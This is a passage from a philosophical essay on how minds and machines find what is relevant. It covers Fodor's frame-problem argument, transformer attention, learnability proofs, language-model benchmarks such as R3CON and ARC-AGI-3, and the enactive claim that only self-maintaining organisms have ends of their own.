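The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described an even simpler method, called take-the-best, in 1996. It compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first cue that favours one of them. Suppose a bettor knows of 50 past pairs of horses in which only one had won its previous race, and that horse finished ahead in 40 of them. Winning the previous race is then a cue with a validity of 40/50 = 0.8. Having run the distance before has a validity of 0.7, and carrying a lighter jockey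 0.6. Now she compares two new horses. Neither won its previous race, so she goes on to the second cue. Only one has run this distance before, so she picks it without comparing the jockeys' weights.

Ignoring some of the cues can make a judgement more accurate as well as faster. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real prediction problems, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues out of 7.7. It fitted the data it had learned from slightly less well than regression, with 75% correct against 77%, but did better on new cases, with 71% against 68%. A method that weighs every cue also fits the accidents of its sample, which can make it less accurate on new cases.

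Critics say that heuristics presuppose relevance, because the bettor's list of cues already leaves out allergies to goldenrod. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist, and Deirdre Wilson, a linguist, offered a more general account in their 1986 book *Relevance*. They hold that information is more relevant to someone the more it changes what she believes or can conclude, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In one example, a woman who dislikes meat and is allergic to chicken asks her host what is for dinner. He could answer that they are having meat, that they are having chicken, or that either they are having chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. The second answer is more relevant than the first because she can draw all the same conclusions from it and also learns that the meal is dangerous for her. The third has the same consequences as the second, but it is less relevant because she first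 has to work out that 7² − 3 is 46.

According to Sperber and Wilson, a listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that has enough effect to satisfy her expectations. She does not have to calculate the relevance of each one. They suggest that the mind can register its own effort, much as people notice that a box is heavy without computing its weight.

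This avoids R2D1's list of things to ignore, but it relies heavily on the order in which things come to mind. The bettor will see why the allergy matters if the connection between pollen and racing is the third thing she thinks of, but not if it would have been the thousandth, because she will have stopped long before then. Sperber and Wilson think evolution has shaped memory and attention to bring up useful things early. This is plausible, but a programmer would still have to work out how to make a computer do the same.

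### Fodor's dissent

Jerry Fodor did as much as anyone to defend the view that thinking is computation, but he did not believe that any existing version of it could explain how people find what is relevant. He gave his fullest reasons in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). In the kind of computation he had in mind, each step depends on the form of the symbols. A program can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" by inspecting that one sentence, whatever else it has stored. Fodor used the word "local" for properties that a sentence has regardless of what else is stored. Relevance is different, and he gave the example of someone who learns that there will be no wind tomorrow. This badly complicates her plans if she meant to sail to Chicago but makes no difference if she meant to drive, and the sentence about the wind doesn't contain that information.

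1. Each step of a computation responds only to local properties of the symbols it operates on.
2. How much a belief matters depends on the thinker's other beliefs, and potentially on all of them.
3. People are often sensitive to how much a belief matters.
4. So either their thinking is not computation of this kind, or each step has to take in everything they believe.

The second possibility in the conclusion is real. A program could treat everything it believes as one enormous sentence, and the properties of the whole would then count as local. But it would have to process that sentence every time it drew a conclusion, which would take far too long. Fodor's argument is therefore about how long computation takes, and does not show that people do anything a Turing machine could not do with unlimited time.

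Fodor also questioned the assumption, common in work on the logical frame problem, that an action leaves most facts unchanged. In an example Gryz describes, Fodor calls a particle a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching it on changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A robot that keeps track of fridgeons could not assume that most facts stay the same. Gryz replies that the strangeness of the property matters little. The location of particles changes even more often, and people ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost everything they do. Choosing which properties to keep track of is thus part of the problem of relevance, and people have to do it too.

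### Limited sensitivity and parallel search

The philosophers Richard Samuels and Peter Carruthers think that Fodor exaggerated people's ability to find what is relevant. Fodor took science as his model because a discovery in one field can unexpectedly bear on a question in another. But scientists can take decades to see such a connection, even with many colleagues to help them. Carruthers adds that even if any belief could affect a decision, it does not follow that every belief must affect each decision. A reader can borrow any book in a library without going through the whole collection. Turing had made a similar point when he called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it.

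Experiments on analogy support them. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. They then asked them how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Roughly 30% found it without a hint, against about 10% of people who had not read the story. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. So most of those who could use the story had failed to see its relevance a few minutes after reading it.

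These results greatly reduce what a theory has to explain, although perhaps one person in five did notice the connection without help. In 2005, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars tried to explain successes of this kind. They objected that Fodor imagines a single central process that has to search through everything. In Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at the same time and compete to place a message in a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning message to all of them. Each process then has to determine only whether the message concerns it. Similarly, cabin crew who need a doctor make an announcement instead of asking each passenger.

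This may explain how the bettor follows the chain from pollen to racing without working through all the others. News of the allergy reaches every process, and one that deals with breathing and one that deals with vets' bills both respond. Because she is thinking about the race, the breathing process gets more support and wins, and its message that the horse will be short of breath then sets off a process that deals with speed. Nothing has to examine the vet's bill and classify it as irrelevant. But the outcome depends on how strongly each process responds, and if many respond strongly to the wrong messages, the workspace will fill with trivia. Shanahan and Baars have replaced one impossible search with many small judgements of relevance, which is progress if a system can learn to make them.

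### How a trained network weighs context

Language models learn something of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers and revise the lists in a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other words into a word's list, giving more weight to the words that are more relevant in the context.

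A pair of sentences that Gryz takes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd shows why context matters. In one, the police refuse to give some students a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence". In the other, the reason is that "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same, but "they" means the police in the first sentence and the students in the second. Suppose that at the word "feared" a network gives "police" a score of 2, "students" 1 and "permit" 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides the result by the total:

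e² + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11

- police: 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67
- students: 2.72 / 11.11 ≈ 0.24
- permit: 1 / 11.11 ≈ 0.09

About two thirds of the information mixed in at "feared" then comes from "police". At "advocated" the first two scores might be reversed, giving "students" the largest weight. The network computes these scores from the words' lists, using other numbers that training adjusted slightly each time the network predicted the next word badly, so no programmer writes the scores by hand. A real model has many attention mechanisms at every layer, and they can specialise in different relations between words.

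Like R2D1, attention evaluates things that turn out not to matter, because it gives every word a score. In a text of 1,000 words, there are up to a million pairs to score at each layer. But scoring a word takes much less computation than one of R2D1's deductions, because each score needs only some multiplication and addition, and a computer can score many pairs at once. It is a harder problem that softmax never gives any word a weight of exactly zero. If one relevant word scores 2 and 1,000 irrelevant ones score 0, the relevant word gets a weight of less than 1%. With a score of 10, it would get about 96%. A network therefore has to learn to make the scores very unequal in long texts.

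Fodor doubted that neural networks could escape his argument, because the strength of a connection stays the same from one context to the next. Attention greatly weakens this objection. The learned connection strengths stay fixed, but the attention scores depend on which words are present, so a sentence about the wind can have a large influence in a text about sailing and very little in one about driving. The result depends on the whole text, even though each step is simple local arithmetic.

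But the whole text contains much less than everything a person believes. Most of what a language model has learned is in its fixed numbers, and attention does not score this knowledge item by item. Researchers only partly understand how a model uses the right piece of it. The weights also reflect relevance to a goal that the designers chose, initially to predict the next word.

### Why learning needs a bias

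Data alone could not teach a network which scores to give. A learner might know only three yes-or-no facts about each horse, which makes eight types of horse. It has seen six of these types, some of which win and some of which lose, but never the other two. Each of those two might win or lose, which makes four possibilities. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both types in one of the four, about one type in two of them, and about neither in the last. Averaged over the four, it is right half the time, the same as if it tossed a coin.

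The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning does better than any other on cases it has not seen. A learner can beat chance only if it favours some possibilities before it sees the data and the world tends to fit that preference. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design is thought to make them easy to train on photographs because it suits the structure of natural images. The theorems rule out only a learner that is better at everything, so there can still be a good learner for any particular problem that an algorithm can solve.

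Turing hoped that a programmer could write a simple program like a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that such a mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A completely blank notebook would never get beyond what its teacher wrote in it, so the machine would need some bias from the start. Turing's procedure for finding a good child machine would supply that bias. He expected the first attempts to fail, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

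Critics of computation can accept all of this, since the human sense of similarity that Dreyfus thought a network would need is a bias, and so are the sensitivities that organisms inherit. The two sides disagree about where a suitable bias can come from, and the theorems show only that a learner needs one. If only a living body with needs can supply it, present AI systems will never have it. But it might also come from a designer's choices, from simulated evolution, or from the large amount of text in which people have recorded what matters to them.

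### Is learning from human behaviour feasible?

Training might still take too long. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that real computers have limited memory and time, so they can compute less than an ideal Turing machine. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that large cases can't be solved in practice. In the best-known attempt to apply this idea to AI, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable (*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, 2024). They assume for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, but claim that nobody can find the right program by training, even if it exists.

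They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her aim is modest. If people might show 5 of 100 possible behaviours in a given situation, a random choice looks human 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better than that. She does not even have to succeed every time she trains one.

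The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It presents a stream of examples, each a string of digits with the answer 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could solve the puzzle as follows:

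1. Train a program on some of the examples.
2. Test it on new ones, and repeat both steps several times.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists.
4. Otherwise, answer that none does.

But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. They consider current AI systems "decoys" that seem human in lenient tests but go wrong in an enormous number of other situations.

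Guerzhoy objects that the proof switches from one learning problem to a different one. Dr. Ingenia has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle can contain almost any examples that a computer could efficiently generate, and her method would have to work on all of them to solve it. Human behaviour is much more orderly than those examples need to be. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

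He shows why this matters by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks succeeded on this large collection more than a decade ago. It would even imply that learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, although this is easy. Because the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to people, it shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

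A problem can be intractable in general while many particular cases are manageable. Gryz gives the example of finding the shortest route through 50 cities, which he thinks no computer could do in our lifetime because there are 50! possible orders, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. But in 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest route through 49 American cities, and proved it was the shortest, without checking every order. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that finding the right weights for a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, even with only two hidden units. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of connections, though the worst-case result means they had no guarantee of success, even where suitable weights existed.

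Someone could try to repair the proof of van Rooij and colleagues by arguing that human behaviour contains examples as hard as any in the puzzle, because people can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn them from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper. Including what they write down in the data may make the learner's task much easier, while leaving it out may make the task unnatural, like predicting a coded message without the secret key. People could not do that either, so a machine's failure would not show that machines are worse than people at finding what is relevant.

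No one has described human behaviour precisely enough to prove whether a machine can learn it, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that one can. The best evidence about what networks can learn from human behaviour therefore comes from training them and testing the results.

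## How well AI systems pick out what matters

The simplest way to test a language model for relevance is to give it a list of facts and ask which ones matter. In Oka's task, which is based on the frame problem, the model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening, including a small car breaking down, children playing in a square, an apartment building at risk of collapsing at any moment, trains running late, and mimosas blooming. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. It is then told that a path near a café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum, so the late trains now matter.

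Oka tested 13 language models on this, five times each, without giving them worked examples. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with up to ten points for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to new information. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine were small open models; the best averaged 28.0 and the worst scored zero every time. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to solve the frame problem.

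The marks are weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o, which gave them, was also one of the 13 models tested, and Oka acknowledges that its marking still needs to be compared with a person's. The prompt contains no map, so a judge could tell only whether a route sounded sensible, not whether it would reach the library. One of the ten facts in the prompt is that the windows of a distant building suddenly start flashing. The judge criticized ChatGPT-4o's answers for ignoring this in some trials and taking it into account in others. But the prompt gives no way to tell whether the flashing is an alarm or sunlight on the glass, whereas a guide in a real city could look again to find out.

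Passing a described case may also not show that a system would cope in a real one. R2D1 got stuck because it had endless implications to consider, whereas a model can easily consider ten sentences one by one. Oka had done most of the selecting by writing the list. A guide on the street would first have to notice, among everything else in view, that the building was unsafe. The result still gives defenders of computation some support, because no programmer wrote a rule that falling masonry matters to pedestrians and mimosas do not. The models learned the kind of common sense that Minsky had expected people to supply by hand.

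Oka's second task concerned the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could mean anything to a system that only manipulates them. The models read about an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. They had to invent a story about it, imagine its emotions and explain how its warmth relates to its absorbing light. A small Llama model that averaged 27.8 on the city task scored 50.2, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 48.4. Answers earned marks for creativity, consistency and style, and a model can write a fluent story about a kluben without any contact with one, so the scores are very weak evidence about grounding.

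### Irrelevant sentences

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Lucy's bank balance after a deposit and a withdrawal, but also mentions Maria's monthly rent. The models of the time solved far fewer problems when these facts were added. They did better when told in the prompt that they could ignore irrelevant information.

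A year later, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published *GSM-Symbolic*. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Irrelevant details like this one reduced accuracy by as much as 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models were imitating reasoning they had seen in training.

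People make the same mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the two numbers. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so children and language models both learn to use all the numbers they are given, and they do so even when the numbers are irrelevant. This shows that both judge relevance unreliably in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't distinguish people from algorithms.

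The models in those studies are now several generations old, and failures on long material are more informative. Michael Theologitis and colleagues report one in *Realize What Matters*. They gave all of Bram Stoker's *Dracula* to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from 2026, and asked it to count and name the people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. The correct answer is 13. The model's response mentioned that nine people had sailed on Dracula's ship, the *Demeter*, but counted only seven of them as dead. It also included an unknown number of children with throat wounds, all of whom survive.

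### Finding Dracula's victims

The novel is a good test because it consists of diaries, letters, telegrams and newspaper cuttings, whose writers mostly don't understand what they are describing. Theologitis and colleagues divided it into 46 documents. In the ship's log, the captain records that his crew are disappearing one by one and that he will tie his hands to the wheel when his strength begins to fail. A newspaper correspondent reports that a ship has come into harbour with a corpse lashed to the helm. Neither writer says that the captain is dead or mentions Dracula. The crew have seen only a "tall, thin man", and a doctor later describes Dracula in similar words in his diary.

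R3CON, the program that Theologitis and colleagues built on the theory of relevance realisation, handles this in three phases:

1. A language model summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then summarises every document again from scratch, this time with the first summaries of all the other documents beside it.
2. The model chooses a structure that suits the question and fills it in from the original documents. For *Dracula* it chose two lists of deaths, one for the voyage and one for the stay, with a name, a cause and a quotation for each.
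3. The model writes and runs small programs to work out the answer from the summaries and the structure.

The rereading in the first phase allows the model to establish that the captain died. In the first summary of his log, he is alive at the final entry but expects to die. The first summary of the newspaper mentions a dead helmsman without identifying him. In the second round, the model rereads the log with the information about the corpse and the newspaper with the information about the captain's plan, and both summaries include his death.

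R3CON named all 13 victims, which nine other systems failed to do. One of them, MemAgent, reads the documents once, in order, and keeps rewriting a short memory. It read about the deaths at sea before reading anything that connected them with Dracula, and they gradually dropped out of its memory. Another, StructRAG, chooses a structure to suit the question but processes each document separately, so it discarded the captain's remark about the wheel.

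Theologitis and colleagues also compared the systems on two large sets of questions about real documents, which is stronger evidence than a single question chosen to illustrate the method. On CorpusQA, which covers finance, education and real estate, R3CON got 70.64% right and the best of the nine other systems got 50.76%. On Loong, which covers academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, R3CON got 37.43% and the best of the others got 29.01%. Removing R3CON's first phase lowered its score by 18.06 percentage points on CorpusQA and 13.47 on Loong, much more than removing the second phase did.

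So the rereading helps, but this only partly supports the theory of relevance realisation, since someone who had never heard of it could also recommend rereading. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 70% on CorpusQA without such a procedure, using the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5. R3CON scored less than a point higher with its weaker model, but its run cost $439, compared with $1,625 for Claude Code. A more capable model apparently does most of what R3CON's designers had to build in for a weaker one.

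Jaeger and colleagues could point out that R3CON covers only part of their cycle. An organism's actions change its surroundings and sometimes its goals, but the 46 documents stay the same each time the model rereads them. A person also supplies the question, and R3CON has no reason of its own to ask one. If someone asked instead who lost money when the *Demeter* ran aground, the cargo would matter rather than the marks on a victim's neck, and R3CON would have to start its summaries again.

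### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 leaves more for the system to find out. It is a set of games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a handful of possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player is not told what the actions do, which shapes matter or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and unlike the others. They keep 110 of the 135 games private so that nobody can prepare a system for them specifically.

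The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it, so the claim is about people as a group. To score a system on a level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful player needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. A system that takes 20 actions where the typical player takes 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%. Later levels count for more. The first level of a five-level game is worth 1/15 of the total, so a system that matched people on the first level of every such game and finished no others would score about 6.7%.

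When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It either failed most of the opening levels, which the designers had deliberately made easy, or completed them very inefficiently. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Luck cannot explain this score, because the designers aimed for levels that random play would complete no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

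Astra's records show how it decided what mattered. It kept short notes in a notation it made up for each game, listing the objects, what each control did and what it planned to do next. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding its way, added a second when it needed rules for combat, and added a third to predict how patrols would move. It checked these predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had told Astra that the game contained patrols, whereas Dreyfus complained that Pengi's designers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant to it.

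Dreyfus might have answered that the designers had still decided what could be relevant in the game, even if they didn't tell the player. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A player cannot look behind the screen or use a key for something its designer never thought of. The games are small worlds to the people who wrote them, even though a newcomer, who has no list of the possibilities, faces a large world.

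### Who selects the context?

The same model scored 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness. A harness is the software that passes the screens to a model, returns its moves and controls what it can see of earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so on turn 5 it has to judge what it will need on turn 50. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the conversation when it gets long.

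TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the sceptical view. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning, but only 62.7% with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. TNW also objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. OpenAI had seen the effect before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, although no leading model had got past the first with the official harness.

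The adapter, however, gives the model no information about the games. An earlier harness from Duke University had its designers' own ideas about the task built into it. The designers had seen three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on yet another the model scored 0.0% with and without it. The designers' ideas evidently suited some games and not others. The Provider Adapter worked on almost everything, which suggests that it supplied memory more than judgement.

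The human players could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Someone who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would probably play much worse, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no sense of what was relevant. Under the Standard harness, a model must also choose the right things to write down. Astra was good at this but far from perfect. It did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), perhaps because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its working into notes it can keep.

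Whether the network or the harness does the selecting matters little to the question of whether an algorithm can find what is relevant, since both are programs. It matters more to how much selecting takes place. Keeping nearly everything postpones the choice, which works in a game of a few hundred moves, but a person's life produces far too much to keep. The adapter does leave something out when it condenses long conversations, but ARC Prize cannot see the hidden reasoning and so cannot check how well the system chose.

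With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The baseline is demanding because it leaves out players who failed to finish a level. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%, in December, again with a provider's adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition result is harder to interpret because entrants can design a system specially for these games and build their own understanding of the games into it.

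### Research questions with no set answer

Researchers, unlike people playing a game, rarely get a clear signal that they have succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work in any field they knew enough about, provided their answers could be checked exactly. It also argued that the models had limited ability to deal with new fields, and that machines were still far from making discoveries that change how people in a whole field think.

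On this view, programs do well once someone has made a problem definite, and badly when they have to decide what would count as progress. Vervaeke and Ferraro's blank-page example concerned the same difficulty. Astra's success does not settle whether programs can make that decision, because the games have definite ways to win, and ARC Prize is still exploring how to test open-ended innovation. But the foundation made its assessment when the best score on its games was 0.50%, and the rise to 62.7% within six months is a reason not to treat such a weakness as permanent.

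### Which claims the results affect

The results count most clearly against the claim that any part of a machine that works without rules can respond only to features someone fixed beforehand. Dreyfus's regress applies to machines in general only if that claim is true. Astra's designers did fix its input, a grid of coloured cells, but a rabbit does not choose its receptors either. The system worked out during play which patterns in the grid were worth tracking and how they related to winning. Roli and colleagues would say that the solution was implicit in what the system started with. But if "implicit" covers solutions to games that nobody had written when they made their argument, being restricted to implicit solutions is not much of a limit.

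The results also bear on Fodor's worry about time. R3CON and Astra both use facts from one place to reassess the importance of facts from another, and both finish within hours. However, they do this imperfectly and with far less material than a person's whole stock of beliefs. R3CON gets more than 60% of the Loong questions wrong.

The test results do not affect other claims. Nobody has produced the complete theory of relevance that Jaeger and colleagues say is impossible, and these systems work without one. Jaeger and colleagues can still call the systems' success superficial, since they never named a task at which a superficial system must fail. The tests also do not show that anything matters to the systems. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it measures and refers to an agent's "own intrinsic drive", but its instructions to every model include the words "Your goal is to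 win." The model has to discover what counts as winning, which means finding the right subgoals. Its final goal comes from the prompt, as the question about Dracula and the trip to the library did.

A better test would require critics to predict where programs will stop improving. ARC Prize, for example, predicted that even systems that solved the games would need many more actions than people do, and it reports that Astra has proved this wrong.

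One could test the larger claim by giving a program and some experienced bettors the same access to a racing stable for a season, including the right to ask questions, and checking their predictions against the race results. Nobody would write a list of facts or know in advance which ones would matter. The most informative cases would be those in which something mattered for the first time, as the horse's allergy did. If the program matched the bettors elsewhere but kept missing these cases, however much memory and training it had, that would be evidence of a limit. If it did as well as the bettors on these cases too, the "semantic residue" that is supposed to escape every algorithm would make no practical difference.

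Jaeger and colleagues also think that finding what is relevant depends on having a life to maintain. A different experiment could test this by giving two robots the same learning program and the same job, but requiring only one of them to find its own power and avoid damage that nobody would repair. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, the robot that has to preserve itself should cope better with surprises in the job. They might object that recharging a battery falls far short of making one's own parts. But if that robot did no better than the other, they would need to explain why self-manufacture should help a system find what is relevant when self-preservation does not.

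## The case that only self-maintaining beings have ends of their own

Even if having to preserve itself made a robot no better at its job, self-preservation could matter for another reason. Astra and R3CON got their final goals from their prompts. A tradition in philosophy and biology holds that a living thing is different, because it has to work to go on existing and so has something at stake before anyone gives it a task. The argument has six steps:

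1. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself, or it ceases to exist.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, and they are good or bad for the living thing itself, not merely for an observer.
3. Staying alive is therefore an end of its own, which nobody assigned to it.
4. Its other ends build on this first one.
5. A program does not make itself, and it does not risk its existence by failing at what it does.
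6. A program therefore has no first end of its own, and its goals come from outside.

The first four steps are meant to show that living things have ends of their own. The conclusion about programs also needs the premise that there is no other way to have such ends. Without that premise, the argument repeats the fallacy that Turing found in the argument from informality.

### From metabolism to purpose

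The philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, gave the argument much of its modern form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, but an animal remains the same animal only as long as it keeps taking in new matter and getting rid of old. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", because the animal doesn't depend on any particular matter but always needs more. He used the idea against engineers who had described self-guiding torpedoes as purposeful. Jonas thought that a torpedo correcting its course towards a ship serves a purpose but has none of its own, because it needs nothing.

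In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described self-maintenance more exactly as autopoiesis, or self-production, a system's continual making of its own parts and boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of the idea. Particles move on a grid, and a catalyst joins pairs of them into links, which can form a closed chain around it. Links decay at random, leaving gaps in the chain. The catalyst keeps producing new links inside, and one of these may fill a gap before the catalyst escapes.

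Maturana and Varela called living systems machines. They thought that purposes belong to observers' descriptions of these systems, and that autopoiesis does not give anything a purpose. *Living systems* compares Maturana's approach with the enactive approach, which grew out of Varela's later work, and finds that the two differ on whether living things must be described in terms of purpose.

Varela had changed his mind by 2002, when he and Andreas Weber returned to Immanuel Kant. Kant had observed that the parts of an organism produce one another and exist for the sake of the whole. He thought that people have to describe organisms as if they had purposes but cannot know that they really do. Weber and Varela replied that autopoiesis, an organism's production of itself, makes real purposes possible. By producing itself, a cell separates itself from its surroundings and gains a point of view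 from which they can be good or bad. Sugar, for example, is food only because some organism can use it to keep itself going.

A candle flame seems to do something similar. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it and creates the draught that brings it oxygen, yet few people think that blowing out a flame is bad for the flame. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, answers that organisms do more than this. A flame burns on a wick that something else made, whereas a cell makes the enzymes and membranes that channel its own chemistry, and each of these helps to produce at least one of the others. This arrangement is called organisational closure, a less formal idea related to Rosen's closed loop. Jaeger concludes that an organism's first goal is to keep making itself, and that "nobody told it to do so".

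The difference between a cell and a flame is real, but it doesn't prove that anything is good or bad for the cell. Someone could accept every fact about how cells make themselves and still say that a dying cell merely stops. Jonas thought that people can see more than that in a cell's death because they are alive and know from the inside what it is to be concerned about one's own existence. That is good evidence about people, and perhaps about dogs, but weak evidence about bacteria. Jaeger doesn't rely on it, since he thinks that an organism can have goals without any cognition or intention. The second step is therefore best read as a proposal about what "good for" should mean. It is reasonable because it explains why poison is bad for the bacterium itself, whereas rust on a car is bad for the car's owner.

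On this view, programs lack the self-maintenance that cells have. Jaeger points out that someone can store, erase and reload a program any number of times without affecting how well it runs. He adds that computers separate software from hardware, while cells combine them, since a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read and copy those genes. Jaeger and colleagues think motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, and that a designer could give a machine only an imitation of it.

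Fragility alone is not enough, however, because a running program is fragile too. The data in a computer's main memory fade within a fraction of a second unless a circuit keeps rewriting them. But the program did not build that circuit and does not repair it. Enactive writers use the narrower term precariousness for a system whose processes would each run down if left alone and keep going only through their joint activity.

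### Better, worse and merely alive

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production, or autopoiesis, cannot explain most of what is good or bad for an organism, because a system either produces itself or does not. A sick or hungry animal still produces itself, so according to the theory of autopoiesis alone, nothing is wrong with it until it dies.

Imagine a cell that has 60 units of energy, uses 5 an hour and dies if its store falls to 10. If it swims one way, it will find 2 units an hour, a net loss of 3, and die after 50/3 ≈ 17 hours. If it swims the other way, it will find 6 units an hour, a net gain of 1. In both cases the cell is alive and rebuilding itself for now, so its self-production gives it no reason to prefer one direction until it is too late to choose.

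Di Paolo's solution was adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself before it reaches the limit of what it can survive. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards that limit from changes that take it away, and acts to reverse the harmful ones. An adaptive cell would turn round while it still had, say, 50 units of energy. It could do this by responding to its falling energy, without knowing anything about death. Di Paolo distinguished adaptivity from robustness, such as that of a cell whose thick wall might let it survive a drought without regulating anything.

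With this correction, the theory can explain how one state is better than another, but a machine can also act before it reaches a limit, as a laptop does when it dims its screen to save a low battery. A defender has to reply that the laptop's limit matters only to its owner, since an empty battery does the laptop little harm, whereas a cell that reaches its limit dies. Adaptivity therefore adds degrees of better and worse only for a system that already has something at stake.

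### Three conditions for agency

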